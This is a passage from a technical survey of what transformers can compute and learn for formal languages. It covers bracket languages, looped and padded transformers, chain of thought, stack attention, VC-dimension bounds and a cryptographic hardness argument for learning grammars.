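balanced(i)   := opens(i) = closes(i)
accept(i)     := matched(i) and balanced(i)
```

Here is how it handles two strings from *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025):

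| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid string | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` |
| opens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid string | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both strings contain three opening and three closing brackets, but closing brackets outnumber opening ones at positions 3 and 5 of the invalid string, so the program rejects it.

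The compiled transformer needs one layer for each level of nested counting, so it needs two here. In the first layer, attention weights all positions so far equally and computes the fractions of the prefix that are opening and closing brackets. Both fractions have the same denominator, so the small per-position network can compare them and mark violations. The second layer's attention averages those marks, and its per-position network checks that the average is zero and that the totals match.

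*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a similar two-layer transformer that codes opening brackets as +1 and closing ones as −1. For the invalid string above, the final balance is 0 and the average violation is about 0.089. In a string of n tokens, this average can be as small as 1/n², or one millionth for 1,000 tokens. A transformer with fixed weights and no layer normalisation therefore can't turn the average into a clear yes or no at every length. Yang and Chiang solve this with layer normalisation, much as Chiang and Cholak did for parity.

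Counting also works for some languages that aren't context-free. For example, Yang and Chiang give a program for strings of a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers. But counting fails for some very simple context-free languages, including Dyck-2.

### Matching brackets of several types

A program that counts round and curly brackets separately accepts `({)}`, because each type is balanced on its own. The strings that pass this test form a language called Shuffle-Dyck, which *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) shows isn't context-free. To recognise Dyck-2, the model has to compare each closing bracket with the opening bracket it closes.

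Depth identifies the opening bracket that a closing bracket matches. Let the depth d(i) be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to and including position i. A closing bracket at position i matches the most recent opening bracket with depth d(i) + 1. In `({})` the depths are 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the closing curly bracket matches the opening bracket at position 2, and the closing round bracket matches the one at position 1.

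David Mix Barrington and James Corbett proved in 1989 that Dyck-k is in TC0 for every k. A suitable circuit computes all the depths in parallel with threshold gates. For every opening bracket j and later closing bracket i, it checks that d(j) = d(i) + 1 and that no position between them has a depth of d(i) or less. It accepts if the two brackets in every pair that passes have the same type, no depth is negative and the last depth is zero. There are fewer than n² pairs and fewer than n positions to check for each, so the circuit has polynomial size and constant depth.

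C-RASP can compute the depths but can't look up a position by its depth, because its counting operation treats all earlier positions that satisfy a condition alike. Yang and Chiang suspected that it couldn't express Dyck-2, and *Between Circuits and Chomsky* proves this using a theorem from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). If a string is cut in two, running a C-RASP program on the second part requires only the value of each count at the cut, because all later counts start from there. Suppose the first part consists of 100 opening brackets of two types. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) such strings, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. Each count has at most 101 possible values, so a program with ten counting operations can distinguish only about 10²⁰ of them. At least two strings must therefore produce the same counts,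 and the program gives the same answer when either is followed by the closing brackets that are correct for only one. Every program has a fixed number of counting operations, so each fails in this way once the strings are long enough.

This proof also applies to masked transformers with a fixed number of bits per number and no position encodings, because Yang and Chiang showed that C-RASP can express everything such transformers recognise. None of them can therefore recognise Dyck-2 at every length, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. Sine and cosine position encodings don't change this, because at fixed precision they only add periodic information about the position, which is the same for all prefixes of the same length.

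A transformer with higher precision can use attention scores that depend on both positions, so it can match depths. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, constructed a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck-k with unlimited nesting:

1. In the first layer, attention with equal weights computes d(i)/i. The division by i is a problem, because the same depth looks different at different positions. The layer therefore also computes (n + 2 − d(i))/i, where n is the maximum length, and layer normalisation scales the pair to unit length. This cancels the i and leaves a direction that depends only on the depth.
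2. In the second layer, each position gives the highest score to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth, which is the innermost bracket still open. The per-position network then allows any opening bracket, or a closing bracket of the matching type.

The second layer uses hard attention. The score of position j is 20 times the similarity of the two depth directions, plus 2 if j holds an opening bracket, plus j/n³ to favour recent positions. The last term has to be tiny, or a recent bracket at the wrong depth could score highest, so the right bracket may score only 2/n³ higher than an earlier one at the same depth. For 1,000 tokens that difference is two billionths, and ordinary softmax would give the two brackets almost equal weight.

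Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, proved that softmax can approximate hard attention closely enough if the scores are divided by a number somewhat smaller than this lead. In the example, this multiplies the scores by more than 500 million, and longer strings need an even larger factor. They also wrote a program for Dyck-k that matches each closing bracket to the nearest bracket at the same depth.

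Weights that recognise Dyck-k exist, but only for somewhat unusual transformers. Yao and colleagues feed the maximum length into the network and use layer normalisation without the small constant that practical implementations add. Yang and colleagues make the attention sharper as strings get longer, or let the position encodings grow. Without some such assumption, Hahn's bound rules out confident answers. These constructions don't settle whether an ordinary softmax transformer could classify Dyck-2 correctly with a shrinking margin, as Chiang and Cholak's does for parity.

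### Limiting the nesting depth

Matching is much easier if brackets nest at most D deep. The language of such strings with k types of bracket, written Dyck-(k, D), is infinite because strings like `()()()…` can be any length. It is still regular, because a finite-state device has only finitely many lists of open brackets to keep track of. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) defines the language for one bracket type by a regular expression, built up one level at a time. At depth 1 it is any number of copies of `()`. At depth 2 it is any number of bracket pairs, each enclosing a string of depth at most 1, and so on.

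With eight bracket types and a depth limit of 10, the finite-state device still needs about 1.2 billion states. A transformer can avoid listing these states.

C-RASP can recognise these languages too. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gives a program with at most three levels of nested counting, whose size is proportional to k·D. Such a program can keep a separate count for each bracket type at each depth. Opening and closing brackets alternate at any one depth, so after a closing bracket of the wrong type, the closing brackets of that type immediately outnumber the opening ones at that depth. In `({)}`, for example, the round bracket at position 3 closes a bracket at depth 2, where no round bracket has opened. With unlimited nesting, the program would need infinitely many counts.

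Yao and colleagues' recogniser for Dyck-(k, D) doesn't count at all. It has D + 1 layers of hard attention and removes matched pairs from the inside out. Each token carries its bracket type in binary, whether it opens or closes, its position i/n, and two bits that record whether it has found its partner and whether there is an error. For eight types this makes seven numbers per token, and in general the width grows with the logarithm of k. Each of the first D layers does the following:

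1. One attention head reads the token itself. Another reads the nearest unmatched token to the left, and a third the nearest unmatched token to the right. For the left-hand head, position j has the score j/n, minus 1 if it is already matched, so the nearest unmatched token always wins.
2. If an opening bracket finds a closing bracket on its right, the small network compares their types. It marks the token as matched if they agree and as an error if they don't. A closing bracket does the same with the token on its left.

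When D = 2 and the input is `({}{})()`, the first layer matches both curly pairs and the final round pair. The second layer ignores these matched brackets, so it can match the round pair around the curly ones. The third layer checks the whole string for errors or unmatched tokens and accepts because there are none. The network would reject a string nested three deep, because the outermost pair would still be unmatched.

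But the number of layers doesn't have to grow with D. If the two-layer generator described above uses D instead of n to encode depth, different depths remain clearly distinguishable however long the string gets. A three-layer variant recognises the language at any fixed D. Its width grows only with the logarithm of k, whereas a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, needs memory proportional to D·log k. This comparison slightly favours the transformer, because it uses about log n bits to store each value, while the recurrent network uses only a fixed number. Yao and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer can't recognise the language with substantially fewer than log n bits per value, even when D is 2.

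They also tested whether transformers learn such solutions in training. For eight bracket types nested up to 10 deep, they trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. They measured how often the model predicted the right closing bracket. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the longer strings when each position i was encoded as a single number proportional to i. It fell on those strings with learned or sine and cosine encodings, although these did just as well at the training lengths. Across sixteen languages, with up to 128 bracket types and depths of up to 15, the two-layer transformers scored above 94% on strings longer than those in training.

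An earlier experiment suggests that training can produce a similar mechanism. Yao and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on brackets and found that its second layer often put nearly all its attention on the innermost open bracket. The pattern became less regular when the brackets were nested more deeply, but this may not matter much for English, where clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

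### Grammars without recursion

Bracket languages have very simple grammars. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* covers a wider range of rules, but excludes recursion. Every path from the root of a parse tree to a token must have the same length d, though shorter paths can be padded with dummy symbols. All rules for a given non-terminal must have right-hand sides of the same length. The task is next-symbol prediction. After any valid prefix, the total probability the model gives to illegal tokens must not exceed a small limit chosen in advance.

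The size of the construction depends on four numbers:

- d is the depth of the grammar.
- c is the number of tree shapes, meaning parse trees with their labels removed.
- M is the largest number of rules at any level below the start symbol.
- B is the length of the longest right-hand side.

The transformer has d ordinary layers, followed by 5d + 7 layers without attention. Each ordinary layer has c attention heads and M neurons, and each later layer has at most 4cBM² neurons. The total number of layers therefore grows linearly with the grammar's depth, and the maximum number of neurons in each later layer grows with the number of shapes and the square of the number of rules.

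Each attention layer has one head for each tree shape. The shape determines which token positions belong to the same phrase. The head collects up to B of these tokens, and the neurons look up the rule with those tokens on its right-hand side and store the symbol on its left. The next layer combines these symbols into larger phrases, much as CYK does but without trying different places to split a phrase. The layers without attention then work from the start symbol down to the tokens, determining at each level which symbols could continue the unfinished phrase.

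Consider a small grammar for English sentences:

- `S → NP VI`, `S → NP VT`
- `NP → Det Noun`, `VI → Iv Adv`, `VT → Tv Det Noun`
- two words each for Det, Noun, Iv, Adv and Tv

The grammar generates 48 sentences, such as "the dog slept quietly" and "a cat followed the dog". Every word is three steps below S, so d = 3. Four-word sentences have one tree shape and five-word sentences have another. The level with the most rules has ten, and the longest right-hand side has three symbols. The construction therefore has three ordinary layers with two heads and ten neurons each, and 22 layers without attention, each with at most 4 × 2 × 3 × 10² = 2,400 neurons. The total can reach nearly 53,000 neurons, more than it would take to memorise the 48 sentences.

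The construction is more useful for deep grammars with few shapes. If every symbol expands into two others over ten levels, all strings have 1,024 tokens and the same tree shape. With at most ten rules per level, ten ordinary layers and 57 others are enough, and none of the later layers needs more than 800 neurons. The grammar still generates more than 10¹⁵⁰ strings if each of the 512 lowest non-terminals in the tree can expand in two ways. In the earlier construction from *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, the number of layers instead grows with sentence length.

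But the number of shapes can grow very fast. If each symbol in a phrase may expand into either two or three symbols, the phrase has 2 possible shapes after one level, 12 after two, 1,872 after three and about 6.6 billion after four. The construction needs one head per shape, so it soon becomes too large to build. The paper acknowledges that its bounds aren't tight for complex real-world collections of parsed sentences.

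The construction also simplifies attention by taking the weights from a fixed table with an entry for each pair of positions up to a maximum length. The weights don't depend on the tokens or on a softmax. Ordinary attention could imitate the table with suitable position encodings, but the heads would have to grow with the context length. A trained transformer with a limited number of heads would more likely have to use the tokens to work out where phrases begin and end, and the theorem doesn't show that it can.

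The construction also idealises how symbols are stored, giving each grammatical symbol its own neurons so that their representations never interfere. Trained models seem to pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The theorem shows that a transformer has room to store a grammar's symbols in an easily readable form, but not that gradient descent produces this arrangement or that a superposed version would work equally well. It also guarantees only that the model avoids illegal tokens, so the model could still give legal tokens very different probabilities from those of a PCFG.

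## What do extra computing steps add?

A fixed number of layers is probably too few to recognise some context-free languages. Jerad and colleagues proved that a transformer can recognise every context-free language if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and enough blank tokens follow the input to serve as workspace. For an arbitrary grammar, however, the number of blank tokens needed is enormous.

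The extra depth comes from looping. A looped transformer, as Merrill and Sabharwal define it in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), divides its layers into a first, a middle and a last block, and repeats the middle block, with the same weights, more times for longer inputs. The blank tokens, or padding, add width instead. Every layer processes them alongside the input, so they take up memory but add no sequential steps. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a July 2025 seminar, that padding alone would not be enough, because a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens recognises exactly the languages in TC0.

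### Halving the parse tree

A looped transformer that runs CYK takes 99 rounds for a string of 100 tokens, even if it fills in all spans of the same length at once. If the string is 50 opening brackets followed by 50 closing ones, CYK can't skip any of these rounds, because the entry for each bracket pair depends on the entry for the pair inside it.

To avoid the wait, Jerad and colleagues borrow a second kind of table entry from the parallel parsing algorithms of the 1980s. An ordinary entry records that a symbol A can produce the tokens between positions i and j. The second kind describes a parse tree with a gap. It records that A can produce the tokens between i and j if B produces those between p and q. For `({})()`, one such entry records that S can produce the whole string if another S produces `{}`. The algorithm can establish this before checking `{}`.

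The algorithm can therefore cut the tree for the 50 nested pairs halfway down. The outer 25 pairs form a tree with a gap, and the inner 25 form a complete tree. The algorithm works on both at the same time, cutting each in half again. Other trees can be divided in a similar way, because every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size, as Camille Jordan proved in 1869. With a grammar in Chomsky normal form, the parse tree for N tokens has 2N − 1 nodes (counting each token together with the symbol directly above it), so about log₂(2N) halvings break it up completely.

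Jerad and colleagues allow two rounds per halving, one to detach the subtree below the chosen node and one to separate its two branches. This gives about 16 rounds for 100 tokens, plus a constant. Their count seems slightly too low, because an entry has room for only one gap. If a tree already has a gap, the algorithm can cut it only along the path from the root to that gap. With this restriction, each halving takes up to three rounds, or about 24 in total for 100 tokens. The number of rounds is still proportional to log N, so the theorem still holds.

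The algorithm doesn't know the parse tree in advance, so it has to try every possible cut of every entry. This is why it needs so much padding:

- An ordinary entry has two positions, i and j, so there are about N² of them.
- An entry with a gap has four positions, i, j, p and q, so there are about N⁴.
- Cutting an entry with a gap at some node in between adds the two positions where that node's span starts and ends, k and ℓ. Each of the N⁴ entries therefore has about N² possible cuts, which makes N⁶ combinations.

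The grammar's symbols only multiply these numbers by a constant. Each combination gets its own blank token, which checks both the tree from i to j with a gap from k to ℓ and the tree from k to ℓ with a gap from p to q. For N = 100, this takes a trillion blank tokens, ignoring constant factors. Only about 1.6 billion of the combinations have their six positions in a valid order, but the construction reserves a token for every combination.

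Each blank token computes which combination it stands for from its own number. With N = 100, for example, a twelve-digit number splits into six two-digit positions, and a constant number of layers can do the equivalent divisions for any N. In each round, the token looks up its two smaller entries and records whether both are true, at least one is false, or the answer is still unknown. Each entry then checks whether any of its cuts is true. After the last round, the end-of-string token reads the entry for S over the whole string.

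CYK works through the cuts one at a time, and a string of 100 tokens has only 166,650 of them. The transformer finishes in a few dozen rounds, but each attention head would have to compare about 10²⁴ pairs of tokens per layer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives 256k tokens as an example of a real model's maximum input length. An input of that length would have enough padding for strings of about eight tokens.

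### Grammars that need less padding

N³ blank tokens are enough for unambiguous grammars, which, as Jerad and colleagues point out, typically include those of programming languages. The construction follows a 1991 algorithm by Michal Chytil and colleagues. It uses only ordinary entries and works upwards from the single tokens.

Suppose the grammar has the rule `A → BC`, and the algorithm has already confirmed that C can produce the tokens from k to j. Then A can produce the tokens from i to j if B can produce the tokens from i to k. The algorithm records this as a link from the entry for A to the entry for B. Similarly, if it has confirmed B, it links A to C. A link involves three positions, i, j and k, so there are about N³ possible links, and each gets a blank token. An entry is true if a chain of links leads from it to a confirmed entry.

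In an unambiguous grammar, at most one chain connects any two entries, so the links leading out of an entry form a tree. The transformer checks whether this tree contains a confirmed entry by evaluating one large OR, which takes about log N rounds. This method would fail if chains could split and rejoin. The usual alternative is to join short chains into longer ones, but that would require trying every midpoint for every pair of entries, which again involves six positions.

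After each pass, the algorithm uses the newly confirmed entries to add more links. One pass is enough for the 50 nested pairs, because each link needs only one confirmed bracket. An entry needs a further pass only if both of its branches took the same number of passes, so each additional pass requires at least twice as many tokens. A string of 100 tokens therefore needs at most six passes. With about log N rounds per pass, the total number of rounds is of order log² N.

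Jerad and colleagues also treat grammars that are both unambiguous and linear, which means that each rule has at most one non-terminal on its right-hand side. Examples include grammars for mirror strings and for a's followed by equally many b's. Every link in such a grammar depends on a single token, so one pass is enough, and each entry has only a fixed number of links. The table gives the requirements for all three cases, with constants left out and logarithms to base 2:

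| Grammars | Blank tokens | Loops | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free | N⁶ | log N | 1,000,000,000,000 tokens, 7 loops |
| Unambiguous | N³ | log² N | 1,000,000 tokens, 44 loops |
| Unambiguous and linear | N² | log N | 10,000 tokens, 7 loops |

These numbers apply when some attention heads can read later tokens. If none can, as in text-generating models, the construction needs one more power of N in each case, or 100 million blank tokens instead of a million for an unambiguous grammar. Jerad and colleagues show only that this much padding is sufficient, so a construction that uses less may exist.

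A transformer can evaluate Boolean formulas without padding if they are in postfix notation, which puts each operator after its operands, so that `(1 and 0)` becomes `1 0 and`. Each operator's own position then serves as its workspace. A fixed number of layers first finds the operands by comparing depths, much as for matching brackets. Once the transformer has computed one operand of an operator, the result either no longer depends on the other, as in `0 and x`, or equals it, as in `1 and x`. In the second case, the operator can point to x. If x is an operator with its own pointer, the first pointer can skip to wherever x points, so each round roughly doubles the pointers' reach. Even a formula like `(1 and (1 and (1 and …)))`, translated into postfix notation, takes only about log N rounds.

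### Training looped transformers

Jerad and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.2 million parameters to recognise six languages. Each transformer had three blocks of two layers. The fixed-depth version ran the middle block once, and the looped version ran it log N times. A third version was looped and also had a number of blank tokens proportional to N. All versions used causal masking and no position encodings.

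The training set for each language consisted of a million strings of up to 50 tokens, and the test set of 2,000 strings of up to 500. For the formulas, the negative examples were well-formed but false, so a model couldn't succeed by checking the syntax alone. For the other languages, they were random strings or edited versions of valid ones. The table gives the accuracy of the best of five training runs, in per cent:

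| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| a's followed by equally many b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Dyck-1 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Dyck-2 | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Mirror strings | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, ordinary notation | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, postfix notation | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain was on postfix formulas, where looping added eight points and padding added nothing further. This fits the theory, in which looping is enough for this language. But 75% is far below the perfect accuracy that suitable weights would give. Most of the other gains are small. With 2,000 test strings, chance alone can produce a difference of two or three points. Variation between training runs might add to this, but Jerad and colleagues report only the best run.

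The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of depth that grows with the input. If the logarithm is to base 2, the looped transformer runs about 22 layers on a string of 500 tokens, while the fixed-depth one runs 6. A fixed-depth transformer with 22 layers might have done just as well. The experiments also didn't test the amounts of padding in the theorems, which for mirror strings would be of order N² rather than N.

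### Writing down intermediate results

A looped transformer keeps its intermediate results in its internal vectors, while a fixed-depth transformer with a chain of thought writes them as tokens and reads them back. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a transformer can recognise any regular language by writing a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input.

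Extra steps help, for example, with the problem of the five cups, which is probably too hard for a single pass. After reading all the instructions, the transformer writes down the arrangement of the cups after the first instruction, then after the second, and so on. For each new token, attention only has to find the latest arrangement and the next instruction. There are 120 arrangements and at most 120 different instructions, so a lookup table with at most 14,400 entries can then give the new arrangement.

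The same approach can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Barcelo and colleagues describe how this works:

1. Each written token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it has just written and the direction in which it has moved.
2. To find the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer adds up all the moves so far.
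3. Attention then looks for the last time the machine was in that place and retrieves the symbol it wrote there.
4. A lookup table determines the next state, symbol and move, and the transformer writes them down as the next token.

Simulating a machine that runs for t steps therefore takes t tokens. A tape can serve as a stack, so a number of tokens proportional to N is enough for Dyck-2. A Turing machine can run CYK in time proportional to N³, so about a million tokens are enough for an arbitrary grammar and a string of 100 tokens, again ignoring constants.

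Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a converse, that a Turing machine can simulate, in roughly t² steps, a transformer that writes t tokens, if t is at least the input length. Together, the results show that transformers with polynomially long chains solve exactly the problems in the class P. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, describes two related results. Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that linearly long chains are enough to solve some NC1-complete problems, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a two-layer transformer with a polynomially long chain can evaluate any circuit of polynomial size.

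Very short chains don't take a transformer beyond TC0. If the chain has only c·log n tokens, there are only polynomially many possible chains. A threshold circuit can try them all in parallel, check for each token whether the transformer would have written it, and use the one chain that passes. Once chains are at least linear in length, longer ones let transformers solve more problems. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved, for example, that n^1.01 tokens solve problems that n tokens can't, without assuming that any complexity classes differ. They didn't show whether any of these problems is a context-free language. About N³ tokens are already enough for every context-free grammar, so chains longer than that can't add any context-free languages.

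The main drawback of a chain is that it is slow, because a transformer can process a million blank tokens simultaneously but has to write a million tokens one after another. For an arbitrary grammar, though, the chain takes far less total work than padding. An attention head compares about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of tokens over a chain of a million tokens, versus 10²⁴ in a single layer for the N⁶ construction.

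### Learning which steps to write

A transformer that uses a chain of thought also has to learn what to write, and the easiest way to teach it is to supply the correct intermediate results. Blank tokens and loops need no such labels, so Jerad and colleagues could train with only the right answer for each string.

Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn a step-by-step solution from such data. Their task resembles following a single cup through repeated rearrangements. The input contains the value of x₀ and instructions such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁), and the transformer has to write down the value of each variable in turn. During training it sees the correct values of all earlier variables, so it only has to learn how to find the next instruction and apply it.

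How well the solution extends to longer chains depends on the instructions. If they work like turning a dial, exactly one instruction leads from any given value to any other, and training on chains of one and two steps is enough for much longer chains. If the instructions can be any rearrangement of five cups, 24 of the 120 possible instructions move a cup from its current place to the correct next one. The transformer can therefore attend to the wrong instruction and still give the right answer, so it learns less reliably to ignore irrelevant instructions. Here the proof only guarantees success on chains twice as long as those in training. To go further, the transformer labels longer chains with its own answers and trains on those, doubling the length each time.

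The proof covers a one-layer transformer with no position encodings, a very large vocabulary and separate training stages for different parts of the network. The instructions name their variables, so the transformer can find the next one by name instead of keeping count. The most important restriction for grammars is that the task requires remembering only one value at a time. The task is NC1-complete if there are at least five values, but it doesn't need a stack, so the proof doesn't show that gradient descent can learn to parse nested structure.

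Other proofs, for tasks that don't involve grammars, need less supervision. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a single-layer transformer with simplified attention learns to follow a path through a graph one step at a time. The model is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, but the training data must include enough examples that take few steps. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses labels for the first step only.

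### Building a stack into the network

Another approach gives the transformer a stack, the kind of memory that context-free languages require. In *Stack Attention* (2023), DuSell and Chiang replaced the ordinary attention in one middle layer with a stack that gradient descent can train. At each token, the layer assigns weights to possible actions, such as adding an item to the stack or removing one, and outputs what is on top. One version averages the results of these actions into a single stack. Another, called nondeterministic, tracks every possible sequence of actions and its weight.

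The two versions should differ most on mirror strings with no marker in the middle. The stack must switch from adding symbols to removing them at the midpoint, but a model that reads left to right can't detect where that is. The nondeterministic version can follow all possible midpoints at once, whereas the averaged stack blends them together.

DuSell and Chiang trained these transformers as language models on five context-free languages. The networks were small, with five layers and 32 numbers per token, according to DuSell's longer account, *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023). The nondeterministic version outperformed both the ordinary transformer and the averaged stack on all three languages that require guessing, including a version of Greibach's hardest context-free language. Even the averaged stack did poorly on unmarked mirror strings. *A Transformer with Stack Attention*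 (2024) proposes another design, in which the stack holds no vectors of its own and attention points to whichever input token is on top. After the layer adds a and then b, attention points to b, and removing b moves it back to a.

Stack attention can learn the stack's actions from ordinary next-token prediction, without labels for them. But the stack at each token depends on the stack at the previous one, so the layer has to process the positions one after another, which slows training. The nondeterministic version also maintains a table over pairs of positions, much like CYK's, so its memory grows with the square of the string length and its running time with the cube.

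## Why might polynomially many examples not be enough to learn a grammar?

Loops, chains of thought and stacks let a transformer express more grammars, but training still has to find the right weights. Training can fail because the examples contain too little information to identify the grammar, or because no fast procedure can extract the information they do contain. Lack of information is rarely the main obstacle, since a learner with unlimited computing time needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the grammar. But for some small grammars, finding the structure from examples probably takes far more than polynomial time.

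### How many strings identify a grammar

Suppose a learner has a finite list H of candidate grammars, one of which is correct. It sees m random strings, each with a label that says whether the string is valid, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. Call a candidate bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of the strings from the same source. The learner needs enough examples to rule out the bad candidates:

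1. A bad candidate labels a random string correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all the labels is less than |H|·e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ if `m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε`.

A grammar in Chomsky normal form with 10 non-terminals and 3 terminals can use 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules of the form `A → BC` and 10 × 3 = 30 of the form `A → a`. Each grammar includes or omits each of these 1,030 rules, so there are 2¹⁰³⁰ grammars, or about 10³¹⁰. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 714, so for 1% error at 99% confidence the learner needs (714 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 72,000 labelled strings.

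With 20 non-terminals there are 8,060 possible rules, and the number of example strings needed rises to about 560,000. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds fewer than a thousand strings. The formula doesn't include the length of the strings. But the guarantee only covers strings from the same source as the examples.

The formula also assumes that one candidate is exactly right. If none is, the learner can pick the candidate with the fewest mistakes. By a similar argument, about 14 million strings are then enough to come within one percentage point of the best candidate, again at 99% confidence.

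None of this gives a way to find the grammar. CYK can quickly check whether one candidate grammar generates one string, but a learner that tested a billion billion candidates per second would need about 10²⁹² seconds to test the whole list.

### How many strings a transformer needs

The same counting argument works for any finite class, such as C-RASP programs up to a given length or transformers whose weights have a fixed number of bits. A transformer with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 settings. If one of them is right, about 1.1 billion examples are enough for 1% error at 99% confidence.

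If weights can be any real number, there are infinitely many settings, and learning theory replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "accept strings with at least t tokens", but none accepts one string and rejects another that is at least as long. The class can therefore label a single string either way, but it can't give two strings all four combinations of labels, so its VC dimension is 1. In general, the number of examples needed for a given error and confidence is roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

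*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) bounds this dimension for transformers with L layers, W weights and inputs of T tokens. It is at most of order `L·W·log(TW)`, and for some of these transformers it is at least of order `L·W·log(TW/L)`. For a transformer with a million weights, increasing the input length from a thousand tokens to a million raises the upper bound by only a third.

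The proof counts how many ways a transformer can label N given inputs as its weights vary. The theorem's transformers use hard attention, so the weights affect which positions attention selects and which neurons are active. These choices depend on comparisons between values, and the number of comparisons is polynomial in T. Once the choices are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and a classical theorem limits how many combinations of output signs such polynomials can produce. To label the N inputs in every possible way, the transformer needs 2^N combinations. Taking logarithms to bound N turns the polynomial in T into a multiple of log T.

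The lower bound shows that the logarithm is necessary. Suppose the input includes a table with all 1,024 sequences of ten bits. The weights store the address of one row, and attention looks up that row. One stored address therefore determines ten labels, and a longer table would let it determine more.

A chain of thought adds little to the number of examples needed if the training data includes every intermediate token. For a chain of T′ tokens, the bound becomes `L·W·log((T + T′)W)`, and a learner can achieve it by choosing any weights that reproduce all the training chains. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that no other way of using the chains needs substantially fewer examples in the worst case. They left open how many examples a learner needs if it sees only the final answers, and they didn't consider how long it takes to find suitable weights.

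Their theorem doesn't cover softmax attention or layer normalisation. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) included both in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, and proved that the VC dimension of a transformer of fixed size grows at most with the fourth power of the input length n. For some transformers, it grows at least in proportion to n. Their example uses n + 1 strings, containing 0 to n ones, and a different position encoding for each way of labelling them. This requires real numbers of unlimited precision to store n + 1 independent answers. With 16-bit numbers, the simple count of settings gives a much tighter bound for long inputs.

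So in principle, lack of data doesn't prevent a fixed-size transformer from learning a language it can recognise. But the bound can grow if the transformer has to grow with the strings. Jerad and colleagues' looped transformers keep the same number of weights, but the number of loops grows with log N and the workspace with N⁶. If each loop counts as separate layers with their own weights, the number of layers L and the number of weights W both grow with log N. The workspace affects the bound only through its logarithm, so the bound grows roughly with log³ N, as long as the construction doesn't need layer normalisation.

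Other constructions grow much faster. The one for grammars without recursion has an attention head for every tree shape, so the bound on the number of examples for that transformer can become too large to be useful. The grammar itself may need less data, because a learner that works directly with rules could have a far shorter list of candidates.

### A secret key inside a grammar

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that a fast learner for small Boolean formulas or finite-state devices could be used to break the RSA encryption scheme. The owner of an RSA key publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number x by computing y, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. The owner decrypts y by raising it to a secret power d and taking the remainder after division by N. Computing d is easy for someone who knows the two primes.

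For example, let N = 51, e = 5 and d = 13. The message 5 becomes 14, because 5⁵ = 3,125 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 51. Kearns and Valiant give the learner 14 and the remainders of its second, fourth and eighth powers, which are 43, 13 and 16. Since d = 1 + 4 + 8, the product of 14, 13 and 16 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the message. The learner has to predict whether the message is odd without knowing which of the four numbers to multiply.

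Anyone can produce training examples for this task by choosing messages, encrypting them and noting which are odd. If a learner could predict whether new encrypted messages are odd, an eavesdropper could train it on such examples and apply it to an intercepted message. Other cryptographers had shown how to recover the whole message from even a small advantage over guessing.

A grammar's rules can encode the secret exponent. A circuit of logarithmic depth can multiply the selected numbers and take the remainder, so a polynomial-size formula can too. Barrington's method turns the formula into a list of instructions for rearranging five cups, where each instruction depends on one input bit. If the string repeats the input often enough, a finite-state device can carry out one instruction per copy while tracking the cups' arrangement and its place in the string. The device needs only polynomially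 many states, and each transition becomes a grammar rule such as `A → 0B`, so the grammar also has polynomial size.

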